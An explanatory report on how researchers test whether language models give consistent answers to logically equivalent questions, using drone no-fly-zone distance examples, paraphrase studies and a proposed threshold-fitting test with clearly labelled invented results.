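# Testing whether language models answer logically equivalent questions consistently across wording, numbers and distance scales

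## What equivalent questions are and why agreement is tested separately from accuracy

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Chatbots and many other products use such models to answer questions. People can ask a model the same question in different words, in metres instead of kilometres, or with larger numbers in the same proportions. Researchers who test consistency check whether the model's answers still agree after such changes.

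Suppose a model is asked whether two drones are inside their circular no-fly zones. One drone is 4 km from the centre of a zone with a radius of 5 km, and the other is 400 km from the centre of a zone with a radius of 500 km. The correct answer is yes for both, because each drone's distance from the centre is 0.8 of the radius. If the model answers yes for one and no for the other, it has made an error, which anyone can detect by comparing the two answers, without the list of correct answers that testers normally use to mark a model.

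The drone questions are logically equivalent because the same facts determine the correct answers to both, so the correct answer to one determines the correct answer to the other. A base question and its variants form a question family, which testers score as one unit. In this report, consistency means agreement among a model's answers to a question family, whether or not the answers are correct. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the research since 2019 in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no commonly accepted definition, and some published definitions contradict each other. Anyone comparing two published consistency figures should first check what each one counts.

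### The relations a tester can use

Some changes to a question don't change its correct answer. A paraphrase alters only the words ("Does the drone lie within the zone?"). A unit conversion states the same quantities in another unit, so 4 km and 5 km become 4,000 m and 5,000 m. Rescaling multiplies every length in the question by the same positive factor. The answer stays the same because, for a distance *d*, a radius *r* and a positive factor *k*, *kd* < *kr* exactly when *d* < *r*. With *k* = 100, the small zone becomes the large one.

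Unit conversion writes the same length in different digits, as when 5 km becomes 5,000 m. Rescaling changes the scale, or physical magnitude, of the quantities in the question, so replacing 5 km with 5 m makes the distance a thousand times smaller, even though the digit stays the same. A tester who uses both changes can begin to separate the effect of the digits from the effect of the distance.

Other changes require the opposite answer. "Is the drone outside the zone?" negates the base question, and "Is the drone farther from the centre than the boundary is?" reverses the comparison. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built 350 families, each with one base question and four reformulations, and labelled every reformulation as preserving or reversing the answer. In one family, the premises are that the ground is wet if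 it is raining and that it is raining. The correct answer to "Is the ground wet?" is yes, and the correct answer to "Is the ground not wet?" is no. Simply swapping yes and no is not enough, because a question whose correct answer is "cannot be determined" keeps that answer when negated.

Monotonicity requires an answer to change in only one direction as a quantity grows. As the drone flies outwards from the centre, the answer to "Is it inside?" can change from yes to no, but not back. A model that answers yes at 3 km, no at 4 km and yes at 4.5 km is therefore inconsistent, wherever the boundary lies. Monotonicity constrains answers less than equivalence does, since a yes at 4 km implies a yes at 3 km, but a no at 4 km leaves the answer at 3 km open. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied the requirement to forecasts of sporting records.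 The world record for the 100 metres can only fall or stay the same, yet GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now old models, gave forecasts for successive years that went both up and down.

Finally, the answers to several questions may have to fit together. If a model is asked how far drones A and B are from the centre and which is nearer, the answers "4 km", "6 km" and "B" cannot all be true, although any two of them could be. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites an earlier question-answering model, Macaw, which answered that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but that a sparrow does not have feet. Probabilities can be checked in the same way. In an example from Fluri and colleagues, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026)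 writes such requirements as logical formulas, including two forms of mutual exclusivity, one of which is spatial.

Fluri and colleagues give the general form of all these relations: if the inputs satisfy a relation *P*, the true answers must satisfy a relation *Q*. When a model's answers violate *Q*, at least one of them is wrong, but we can't tell which from the violation alone. One violation shows that the model is inconsistent, but no number of passed checks proves that it is consistent everywhere.

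### Origins in software testing and early paraphrase tests

The idea is older than language models. Software testers call a means of deciding whether a program's output is correct a test oracle. They often don't have one, because the correct output is unknown, ambiguous or takes too much work to determine. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the oracle problem. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed getting around it by running the program again on a related input and checking the relation between the outputs.

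One example from Chen and colleagues uses a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from *x* to *y* must equal the distance from *y* to *x*, and the distances from *x* to any point on the route and from that point to *y* must add up to the total. Chen and colleagues put a fault in one line of code, so that the program overwrote a stored distance instead of keeping the smaller of two values. The program then returned a distance of 34 for one trip, which did not look wrong. Running the return trip and the two legs separately exposed the fault.

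Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives a simpler one: negating a number must leave its square unchanged. Once someone has worked out the relation, a computer can generate as many pairs of inputs as the tester wants, with no labelling by hand.

The method is less precise for language than for arithmetic. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied 36 relations to three language models in about 560,000 tests. The average failure rate was 18%, but Terragni reports that only about 62% of the 937 violations the team checked by hand were real faults. Some rewordings had changed the meaning, and some pairs of outputs differed although both were acceptable. A yes-or-no question about a drone avoids most of the trouble with comparing outputs, but testers still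 need to check that the rewording asks the same thing.

Paraphrase tests of question-answering systems predate chatbots. Gan and Ng found in 2019 that such systems lost accuracy when someone rephrased the questions, a result that *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites among its forerunners. For *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues assembled 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. A model had to fill the blank in "*Homeland* premiered on ..." and again in "*Homeland* originally aired on ...", and a consistent model would name the same network both times. BERT-large, a leading model of the time, gave the same answer to both sentences in 61.1% of such pairs. Researchers still use this design, which measures agreement and correctness separately.

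### How a model produces an answer

Before a model processes a question, software cuts the text into tokens, short pieces that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. The model uses these tokens to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. It may always pick the most probable token, or it may sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens.

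The probabilities depend on numerical weights inside the model. During training, an algorithm adjusts these weights whenever the model makes mistakes on examples, a process that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts with hand-written instructions. So no programmer has written a rule that 4 out of 5 and 400 out of 500 are equivalent, and the model treats them alike only as far as training has led it to. Rewording a question changes the sequence of tokens, which can shift the probabilities enough to turn a narrow yes into a no.

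*TokSuite* (2025) describes how GPT-4 splits a run of digits into groups of three from the left, so that "1337" becomes "133" and "7", while other models split every digit separately. Under GPT-4's rule, "5000" becomes "500" and "0", and "5,000" is split differently again. The model therefore receives quite different input for 5000 m and 5 km, although the lengths are equal. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which the choice of splitting changed how well models did arithmetic, with single digits giving better results. Digit splitting is therefore a plausible source of inconsistency between units, but these experiments do not show that it caused any particular wrong answer about a distance.

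Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For the drones, the chain might convert the units and divide the distance by the radius to get 0.8. Two differently worded questions could then lead to the same intermediate result. But the model generates the chain token by token, like any other text, so the chain can also contain errors. Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of the Qwen 3 model with and without this reasoning. Reasoning improved both accuracy and consistency, but considerable instability remained.

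Sampling can also make a model give different answers to the same prompt. The system that serves the model to users can cause this repeat variation too. A yes for the 4 km drone and a no for the 400 km drone may therefore have nothing to do with distance. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can exaggerate inconsistency because it makes the model produce tokens it normally wouldn't. To account for repeat variation, *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, asks a model every question ten times and measures both the share of correct runs and the share of questions answered correctly all ten times. Separating repeat variation from the effect of distance takes repeated runs and some statistics when scoring the results.

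### Accurate but inconsistent, consistent but wrong

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the answer key. Suppose two models answer 100 families of five equivalent yes-or-no questions. Model A gets one question wrong in every family. Model B gets every question right in 80 families and every question wrong in the other 20. Both have an accuracy of 80%, with 400 of 500 answers correct, but model A gives inconsistent answers in every family and model B in none.

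A pair of drone questions has four possible outcomes. The table below lists the answer for the 4 km drone first, and only that answer counts for accuracy. The percentages come from *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, in which Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) sorted 23,170 results from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 into the same four categories.

| | Answers agree | Answers disagree |
|---|---|---|
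| **Answer correct** | yes, yes (84.5%) | yes, no (6.8%) |
| **Answer wrong** | no, no (5.2%) | no, yes (3.5%) |

The questions came from finance, mostly from professional examinations, and each result covered a base question and three variants of it. A result counted as agreement if it scored at least 0.8 on a consistency scale from 0 to 1. Most wrong answers (about 60%) counted as agreement, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

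Perfect accuracy guarantees perfect consistency, as *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out, so a rise in consistency may be just a by-product of better accuracy. However, a model can be consistent and still be wrong. Elazar and colleagues included a trivial baseline that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact, and it was 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate.

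Real models can show the same pattern in milder form. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), a study of medical questions, Gemma 2 had the highest consistency scores (0.845 to 0.888) and the lowest accuracy (33.0% to 43.5%). Llama 3.2 was less consistent but the most accurate on most of the question sets. The study concludes that the two measures are independent, which is too strong as a general claim. The study compared a few small models, and Zhang and colleagues found that, for individual questions, the odds of an error were about eight times higher when the answers disagreed.

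### Relying on a single answer

Most people ask a question once, in whatever words and units come to mind. A drone operator who asks a question in kilometres and gets a yes would not know that the same question in metres would have got a no. Published accuracy figures are of limited help because they usually cover only one wording of each test question, and a model can get different questions wrong under different wordings while its overall accuracy stays the same.

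Faghih and colleagues give an example of this. On a set of factual questions, a small Qwen 3 model had the same accuracy, 16.9%, on the original wording and on the majority answer across paraphrases. Yet for 23% of the questions, the verdict on the original answer differed from the majority verdict, with gains on some questions offsetting losses on others. The team had turned sampling off, so random variation between runs does not explain the difference. Stronger models did better but were still inconsistent. GPT-4.1 solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, but for 15% of the problems it was right under some wordings and wrong under others. Gu and Chen found a wider gap using more demanding logical rewrites and a stricter standard than agreement alone. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of base questions correctly but got every version right in only 60.3% of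 question families.

How much consistency matters depends on the use. Novikova and colleagues single out medical, legal and financial decisions, along with critical systems such as autonomous vehicles, where conflicting answers can become a safety risk, but they note that variety is welcome in brainstorming. Consistency matters when asking whether a drone is inside a no-fly zone, because the question has one right answer and someone may act on the model's response.

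Asking a question in a second, equivalent form takes little effort, and disagreement between the answers is a good reason to stop and check. People tend to trust agreement too much. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, keeping only the results with high agreement would retain about 90% of them and cut the error rate by roughly a third, but most of the errors would be among the results kept. Consulting a second model would not reliably catch them either, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared wrong answers far more often than they would if their mistakes were independent.

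## Deciding which questions must receive the same answer

Two different answers reveal an error only if the questions have the same correct answer. Testers have to decide whether they do before running a model, and it is easy to get this wrong when the questions involve distances. The table lists three questions a drone operator might ask and how two changes should affect the answer to each.

| Question | Lengths in other units | All lengths multiplied by 100 |
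|---|---|---|
| Is a point 4 km from the centre inside a zone of 5 km radius? | No change | No change |
| Is the drone near the zone? | No change | May change |
| How far should the drone stay from the zone? | Same distance | Depends on speed, position error and rules |

The first question gives two lengths to compare, so its answer stays the same when both are scaled equally. The tester only has to say whether the boundary counts as inside, or avoid points that lie exactly on it. Questions that use "near" or "how far" don't give a second length for comparison. People infer one from the situation, which changes when a 5 km zone becomes a 500 km zone.

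### How people use "near"

The distance at which something still counts as near depends on the scene. Zariņa, Šķilters and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Scale on the Perception of Proximity as Represented in Latvian*, showed 48 photographs of everyday scenes to 25 native Latvian speakers. Each photograph contained two objects, such as a pen and a notebook, or a ball and an electricity pole. The participants rated five Latvian expressions, including the word for "near", from 1 (not appropriate) to 5 (appropriate) as descriptions of where one object was relative to the other.

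In large scenes, "near" scored between 4.1 and 4.3 on average for objects 5–6 m apart. In small scenes without people, it scored 4.1 to 4.2 for objects 20–25 cm apart, so the same word suited distances that differed by a factor of 20 or more. But at about 30 cm in the large scenes, "near" scored only 2.2 to 2.8, apparently because the speakers preferred "at" and "next to", which scored 4.5 or more.

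The speakers were rating how well a word fits, and in the large scenes their rating for "near" went up as the objects moved apart. A tester who treated these ratings as answers to whether the objects are near each other would find the speakers inconsistent. But someone who prefers "next to" for a ball 30 cm from a pole would probably still say yes if asked whether the ball is near the pole. For testing monotonicity, a yes-or-no question is therefore safer than asking a model to choose the best word.

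Zariņa and colleagues also point out that people may judge A's nearness to B differently from B's nearness to A. Swapping the two objects therefore doesn't change the answer to a question about their distance in kilometres, but it can change the answer to whether one is near the other. The experiment was small, covered one language and tested distances only up to 6 m, so it gives no threshold for drones. It does show that a model whose answer changes between 4 km and 400 km could be following ordinary human usage.

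A tester can still use "near" in some variants, such as those that only change the units. The answers for 4 km and 4,000 m must agree because the situation is the same. To rescale the question as well, the tester can make "near" as exact as "inside" by defining it, for instance by counting a drone as near if it is less than a fifth of the zone's radius from the boundary.

### Why a safety margin need not grow with the zone

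How far a drone should stay from a boundary depends partly on how fast it flies. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (Azeem, Tareen and Ullah, 2026) describes a system that tracks a drone by satellite and slows it as it approaches a geofence, the virtual boundary of its permitted area. In the simulations, the fence lay 50 km from the starting point and the drone began to slow 1 km before it. A drone that failed to slow would cross that last kilometre in 20 seconds at 50 m/s, the highest speed simulated, and in 200 seconds at 5 m/s.

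The system needed about one second to react, nearly all of it spent waiting for the next GPS position, which was accurate to within 2 m. These figures give a minimum for the margin. Before the drone even begins to brake, it needs a distance of

*m* = *vt* + *e*,

where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *e* the position error. At 50 m/s this comes to about 54 m, and at 5 m/s to about 7 m. Braking adds more. The radius of the fence does not appear in the formula.

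If a tester divides every distance on the map by 1,000, the fence is 50 m away and the margin is 1 m, which is less than the GPS error. A drone at 50 m/s would cross that margin in 0.02 seconds. Enlarging the map is less dangerous, but scaling the margin with it is just as arbitrary. A model that recommends the same margin for a 5 km zone and a 500 km zone, with the same drone, may well be right, but a test that expected a margin 100 times wider for the larger zone would mark it wrong. A legal minimum distance would also stay the same, unless the rule ties it to the zone's size.

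The researchers chose the 1 km margin themselves and have tested the slowing-down only in simulation, so the margin should not be read as a recommendation. But a tester can use the formula to turn a request for advice into a fair test. If the question states the speed, the reaction time and the position error, and asks only for the distance the drone needs before it brakes, the answer no longer depends on judgement. The tester can then change the zone and expect the same answer, or double the speed and expect *vt* to double.

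### The objection from ambiguity

The same argument applies beyond distance. Many reported inconsistencies might come from questions that have more than one reasonable reading. If a model interprets two wordings differently, it is answering two different questions, and both answers may be correct.

For example, the writer of the forum post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* put that question to GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and told it to answer with a single word. It answered "Yes", both to that question and when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December. Most people would take "December" to mean the most recent one and answer no to both. GPT-5, set to do minimal reasoning, answered no even less often than GPT-4.1, but it was more likely to reply "Unclear" or "Year?".

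One reader of the post pointed out that the model, limited to a one-word answer, could not ask which year the user meant. Another reader had taken the title to refer to December 2016. Some could not reproduce the answers in Claude's own app, where hidden instructions tell the model today's date, whereas the writer had used models without such instructions. A model that doesn't know the date can't know which December was the last one, so the question was not really the same in the two set-ups.

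One reply to the objection is that a good model should ask what the user means, or at least resolve the ambiguity the same way each time. GPT-4.1 did not resolve it consistently. When the writer asked whether the people ruling Germany on 7 December were Nazis, the model gave "yes" a probability of 100%, but for 12 December it gave 20%. If "December" means last December, the answer is no for both dates. The writer suspects that the model associated 7 December with the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor.

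Even this is not clearly a failure, because, as another reader observed, people also infer a year from a famous date, as in "Who attacked America on September 11th?" Someone would have to ask people both questions about Germany to find out whether the model's switch is unreasonable. The post shows that such cases exist, but its writer ran few systematic tests and called it low-effort, so it doesn't show how much of the inconsistency in larger studies they explain.

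Testers can fairly expect a model to point out an ambiguity only if the answer format allows it. Gu and Chen let models answer "Cannot be determined", but models can overuse that option. On 250 questions about words such as "all" and "some", GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort chose it 119 times and was wrong every time. Testers who want to reward models for noticing ambiguity should therefore include clear questions too, and mark "Cannot be determined" as an error on those.

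### Checking that two questions ask the same thing

The first step is to write down the condition behind each variant. If *d* is the drone's distance from the centre and *r* is the radius, "Is the drone inside the zone?" means *d* < *r*. For a zone with a 5 km radius, "Is the drone within 5 km of the zone?" has a different condition, *d* ≤ *r* + 5 km, because it measures from the edge, even though it looks like a simple rewording. A drone 8 km from the centre is outside the zone but within 5 km of it. Rounding can also change the condition. Converting 5 km to "3 miles" shrinks the radius to about 4.83 km, which puts a drone 4.9 km from the centre outside the zone instead of inside it. Both are cases of meaning drift, an unintended change of meaning caused by rewording a question.

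A question can match its logical formula and still be worded in a way that favors one answer. For example, "Isn't the drone inside the zone?" invites a yes. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that inserting a negation can encourage a model to agree with the questioner, so it uses symmetrical pairs such as "Is it true that" and "Is it false that".

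Next, someone who didn't write the variants should compare them with the original. For *Hallucination-R1* (2026), at least three graduate students judged each of 500 pairs, and the majority decided. They saw only the two questions, and had to reject a pair if the rewording added, removed or changed any important entity, relation or condition. A separate model can make the same check on more pairs. In *The Wording Effect* (2026), Thakur, An and colleagues had a model check whether a reader who had never seen the original would reach the same answer from the rewording alone. This standard allows "30 minutes" in place of "half an hour", but not "72 hours" in place of "8 days".

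Simple software can catch cruder faults. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the numbers in 400 rewordings with those in the originals and found that they rarely differed. It also found six rewordings that broke off mid-sentence, and eight questions whose rewordings were identical to one another, which guaranteed a perfect consistency score. Comparing numbers would miss the confusion between "within the 5 km zone" and "within 5 km of the zone", since the numbers are the same. It would also raise false alarms on unit conversions unless the software first converted everything to one unit.

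It also helps to have people answer the questions themselves, ideally with different people seeing each variant so that nobody adjusts one answer to match another. This human baseline can reveal vagueness that testers would miss if they only asked people whether two questions mean the same thing. Two wordings of "Is the drone near the zone?" may seem to mean the same thing, yet the people who answer them may split evenly between yes and no. If nearly everyone gives the same answer to both variants, a tester can reasonably expect a model to do the same. If people split, the tester should label the family as vague and report its results separately.

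Finally, the tester has to discard, correct or label the doubtful pairs, preferably before seeing the model's answers. A tester who has already seen them may be tempted to look for faults only in the pairs that produced surprising results. To avoid this, the team that found the truncated rewordings kept every question and reported the faults.

### How thoroughly the paraphrase studies checked

Published studies differ widely in how they checked their rewordings, and few report the share they rejected. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five rewordings for each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. They excluded 31 questions (about 0.06%) that the model refused to reword, and reported no exclusions for changed meaning.

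Lunardi and colleagues have indirect evidence that their rewordings kept the meaning of the questions. Models gave more distinct answers as the team added rewordings, in either order, but adding a version of a question can never reduce the number of distinct answers. Average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the fifth rewording, which would also be expected if the two were faulty equally often. The team left manual checks to future work.

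Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, filtered the questions before rewording them. He dropped those with fewer than ten words because short questions tend to be underspecified, which would have excluded the nine-word question about Obama. Two models then reworded each remaining question, but Choi doesn't describe checking whether each rewording kept the original meaning. Of 31,610 questions, he then kept only the 10,274 that a small Llama model reliably answered correctly in some versions but not in others.

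That last step could raise the share of faulty rewordings, since a model may change its answer because the question's meaning changed. If 5% of the 31,610 questions had a faulty rewording, and all of those produced a disagreement, they would make up about 15% of the final set. The 5% is hypothetical, as nobody has measured the real figure.

Gu and Chen reviewed every base question by hand before adding reformulations, then audited the finished families. They corrected faulty families instead of rejecting them, but did not report how many they corrected. They also did not measure whether independent checkers would agree.

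Thakur and colleagues discarded every variation that failed their model's check, which left 20.2 per problem on average, but they do not state how many failed. They acknowledge that no humans checked the results, and one of their own examples may be invalid. The original problem is to add up the thicknesses of some books, which are given. The rewording, which they print in shortened form, consists of questions such as "What is the thickness of the third book?" and contains no measurements. The model Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, and the team counted this as a failure. If the full rewording also left out the measurements, Phi-4 was right. Splitting problems into smaller questions in this way reduced the number of correct answers more than any other type of rewording in the study.

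The most thorough checks come from Faghih and colleagues. They removed rewordings that shared too many words with the original, had a model judge whether the meaning was the same, and used a second model to test whether each question implied the other. Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the automatic verdict in 92.4% of cases for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in up to 98.0% for the other sets. (*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) has the same numbers of pairs for three of the sets and similar agreement, so it probably draws on the same annotations and is not independent support.)

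Even with 92.4% agreement, errors add up within a question family. Each mathematics problem had 8.44 rewordings on average. If 7.6% of the rewordings were faulty and the faults were spread at random, about half of the families would contain at least one. This matters a great deal for scores that require a correct answer to every version. The true share may be lower, since faults may cluster in a few difficult problems and the human judges can also be wrong.

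Faghih and colleagues don't report what share of rewordings failed their original checks, but they repeated the analysis for the mathematics problems with a second judge that also had to approve each rewording. GPT-5 accepted most of the rewordings that the first judge had approved, and the average fell from 8.44 to 7.30 per problem. GPT-5.4-mini rejected nearly half, and the average fell to 4.37. Whether two questions count as the same evidently depends on the judge, and researchers who use only one can't detect this.

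The team concluded that its findings did not depend on how strict the checks were, and that holds for the weaker models. For the smallest Qwen 3 model, the verdict for the original wording differed from the majority verdict on 17.7% of problems under the original checks and 18.8% with GPT-5 as the second judge. But for GPT-4.1-mini the share fell from 2.66% to 1.35%, and for GPT-4.1 from 3.09% to 1.98%. These shares represent few problems, and the rejected rewordings may have been harder as well as less faithful. Still, a third to a half of the apparent inconsistency in these two models disappeared under the stricter check, so rewordings that change a question's meaning can seriously distort the results for models that rarely contradict themselves.

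## Testing distance thresholds from metres to hundreds of kilometres

Comparing a drone at 4 km with one at 400 km can reveal an inconsistency, but it doesn't show where the answers change. To find where they change, a tester can move the drone across the zone's boundary in small steps, then repeat this for zones of very different sizes. No published experiment appears to do this with no-fly zones, so the test below is a design with invented sample results. Related experiments have tested where models separate "close" from "far" and the distance at which they stop recommending a walk.

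### The no-fly-zone test

The tester chooses three radii (50 m, 5 km and 500 km) and eight ratios of distance to radius (0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.95, 1.05, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5). Multiplying every radius by every ratio gives 24 distances. At a ratio of 0.9, for example, the drone is 45 m, 4.5 km or 450 km from the centre, depending on the radius. These three questions differ only in scale, and the correct answer to each is yes. The design leaves out a ratio of 1.0, which would put the drone on the boundary.

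Every prompt has the same wording apart from the lengths:

> A circular no-fly zone has a radius of 5 km. A drone is flying 4.5 km from the centre of the zone, measured along the ground. Is the drone inside the zone? Answer yes or no.

The words "measured along the ground" rule out straight-line distance. A drone hovering 60 m above the centre of the smallest zone is directly over the zone, but its straight-line distance from the centre exceeds the 50 m threshold.

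The tester asks each question 20 times to average out variation between answers, which gives 480 answers in total. Each repeat starts a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence it. If the model always picks the most probable token, repeating a prompt adds little, and it is better to vary details that can't affect the correct answer, such as the order of the first two sentences. With some models, the tester can also read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, which makes repeats unnecessary.

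A model may tend to say yes, and would then say that drones just beyond the boundary are inside the zone. The tester can detect this by also asking "Is the drone outside the zone?", since the same tendency would make the model say yes for drones that are still just inside the boundary. If the answers to both questions switch before the drone reaches the boundary, the cause must be something else, such as the size of the distances.

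The format of the numbers can also affect the answers. At a ratio of 0.95, the three distances are 47.5 m, 4.75 km and 475 km, so only the largest has no decimal point. Adding a fourth radius of 50 km controls for this, because every question about that zone contains the same numbers as the matching question about the 50 m zone, with "km" in place of "m". Differences between the answers for these two zones could still come from errors with units.

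The tester should run the test with and without a chain of thought and record the results separately, because scale may affect a model more when it can't write out the division first.

### Finding the ratio at which the answers switch

For each radius, the tester fits a curve to the share of yes answers:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*(*q* − *t*)))

Here *q* is the ratio of distance to radius, and fitting means finding the values of *t* and *s* that make the observed answers most probable. When *q* equals *t*, the exponent is zero and the probability of yes is one half. So *t* is the revealed threshold as a ratio, and multiplying it by the radius gives the threshold as a distance. The parameter *s* describes how abruptly the answers change. A model that answers perfectly has a threshold of 1.0 at every radius and a very steep curve.

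The table gives invented results for one model. Each entry is the number of yes answers out of 20.

| Radius | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | between 0.95 and 1.05 |
| 5 km | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 500 km | 19 | 16 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |

This imaginary model handles the two smaller zones well. For the 500 km zone, its answers switch at about 420 km, a threshold of 0.84, and it wrongly places a drone 450 km from the centre outside the zone in 12 of 20 answers. Its accuracy for that zone is 77.5%. Of the 36 errors, 32 concern drones that are inside the zone, an imbalance that the accuracy figure does not show.

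For the 50 m zone, every answer at a ratio of 0.95 is yes and every answer at 1.05 is no, so any threshold between the two fits equally well. Software will still return a single number, but the tester should report the range, or narrow it by adding ratios such as 0.99 and 1.01.

The tester should also report how steep the curve is, because a model that answered at random would produce an almost flat curve whose halfway point could fall nearly anywhere, even at 1.0. The results should include the raw counts, since a smooth fitted curve can hide breaches of monotonicity, such as 5 yes answers at 0.95 and 15 at 1.05. The tester also needs a confidence interval to decide whether a threshold of 0.84 differs from 1.0 by more than chance.

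### Replacing the radius with "near"

In a second version, the prompt gives no radius: "A drone is flying 4.5 km from a no-fly zone. Is the drone near the zone?" What counts as near may rightly change with the situation, so there is no correct threshold, and without a radius there is no ratio to vary. The tester instead uses a single series of distances from 10 m to about 500 km, each roughly three times the one before, and fits

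P(yes) = 1 / (1 + (*d*/*D*)^*s*)

where *d* is the distance and *D* is the distance at which yes and no are equally likely. This is the same curve as before, applied to the logarithm of the distance. A step from 10 m to 30 m therefore counts as much as a step from 10 km to 30 km.

Even so, the tester can check whether the answers are monotonic and whether *D* is the same in metres and kilometres. The tester can also specify that the zone surrounds a stadium, a city or a country, ask people the same questions, and compare how *D* changes for the model and for people.

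The answers about "near" can also help explain errors about "inside". Suppose a model's answers switch from near to not near at 20 km, and the model also associates short distances with being inside a zone. It will then say yes too readily for the 50 m zone, where every drone is close by, and no too readily for the 500 km zone, where every drone is hundreds of kilometres from the centre. The fitted ratios would be above 1.0 for the small zone and below 1.0 for the large one. Ratios of 1.0 for every zone would suggest that the model relies on the stated radius, as it should.

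### Where models separate "close" from "far"

In *Metric Reasoning in Large Language Models*, O'Sullivan, Schneider and Samet (2024) tested whether models adjust what they mean by "near" and "far" when a question supplies reference points that set the scale, and concluded that the models could not. In the design above, the equivalent result would be the same *D* whether the zone surrounds a stadium or a country. Their short conference paper appeared in November 2024, before today's models, so it is useful mainly as history.

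Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, measured distance thresholds for eight small open models (0.6 to 8 billion weights). They used 506 wards (small electoral areas) in UK metropolitan districts and labelled two wards as close if they were at most 47.76 km apart. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as "Is X close to Y?" and "Is X far from Y?", and multiple-choice questions that asked which of three wards was close to, or far from, another. The prompts named the places but gave neither the distances nor the cutoff. The team repeated the procedure for the United States with a cutoff of about 1,637 km.

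To find a model's revealed threshold, the team sorted the pairs of places into those the model had in effect called close and those it had in effect called far. For each group, they drew a smooth curve showing how common each distance was, and they took the distance where the two curves crossed as the threshold. The table shows the model's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions when its answers are judged by its own threshold instead of the team's label.

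| Model | UK, yes or no | UK, multiple choice | US, yes or no | US, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 km (70.0%) | 43.2 km | 1,824 km (48.8%) | 1,366 km |
| Ministral-8B | 20.9 km (60.3%) | 44.0 km | 1,226 km (58.5%) | 1,571 km |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 20.8 km (65.3%) | 56.4 km | 1,035 km (64.2%) | 1,496 km |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 19.7 km (64.4%) | 28.1 km | 345 km (80.0%) | 1,486 km |
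| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.4 km (50.0%) | 45.1 km | 1,293 km (50.1%) | 1,509 km |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.5 km (50.1%) | 44.4 km | 1,724 km (50.3%) | 1,605 km |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9 km (55.9%) | 43.7 km | 1,055 km (60.0%) | 1,504 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.7 km (57.1%) | 44.9 km | 1,583 km (52.8%) | 1,453 km |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the UK threshold rises from 16.8 km to 43.2 km when the format changes from yes-or-no to multiple choice. Radouane et al. conclude that models apply a stricter standard for closeness than the label when they answer yes or no, and that the multiple-choice options shift their answers towards the label. Several of the figures mean very little, despite their apparent precision.

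Some of the models performed at chance. On the UK yes-or-no questions, the threshold for Qwen3-0.6B is 47.4 km, almost exactly the label, yet its accuracy was 50.0%. It answered both "Is X close to Y?" and "Is X far from Y?" correctly for only 0.1% of pairs. Together, these two figures mean that it gave the same answer to both questions almost every time. Almost every pair of wards therefore went into both groups, so the two curves were nearly identical and tiny differences determined where they crossed. The US threshold for Llama-3.1-8B is similarly weak. At 1,824 km, it gives an accuracy of 48.8%, which is lower than with the team's label, so it can hardly be the model's own idea of "close".

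The crossing point also depends on which distances the team sampled. Let *h*(*d*) be the share of sampled pairs at distance *d*, *g*(*d*) the share of those pairs that the model labels close, and *G* the share it labels close over the whole sample. The curve for "close" is then *h*(*d*)*g*(*d*)/*G*, and the curve for "far" is *h*(*d*)(1 − *g*(*d*))/(1 − *G*). They are equal when *g*(*d*) = *G*, so they cross where the model is evenly split between close and far only if *G* = 1/2.

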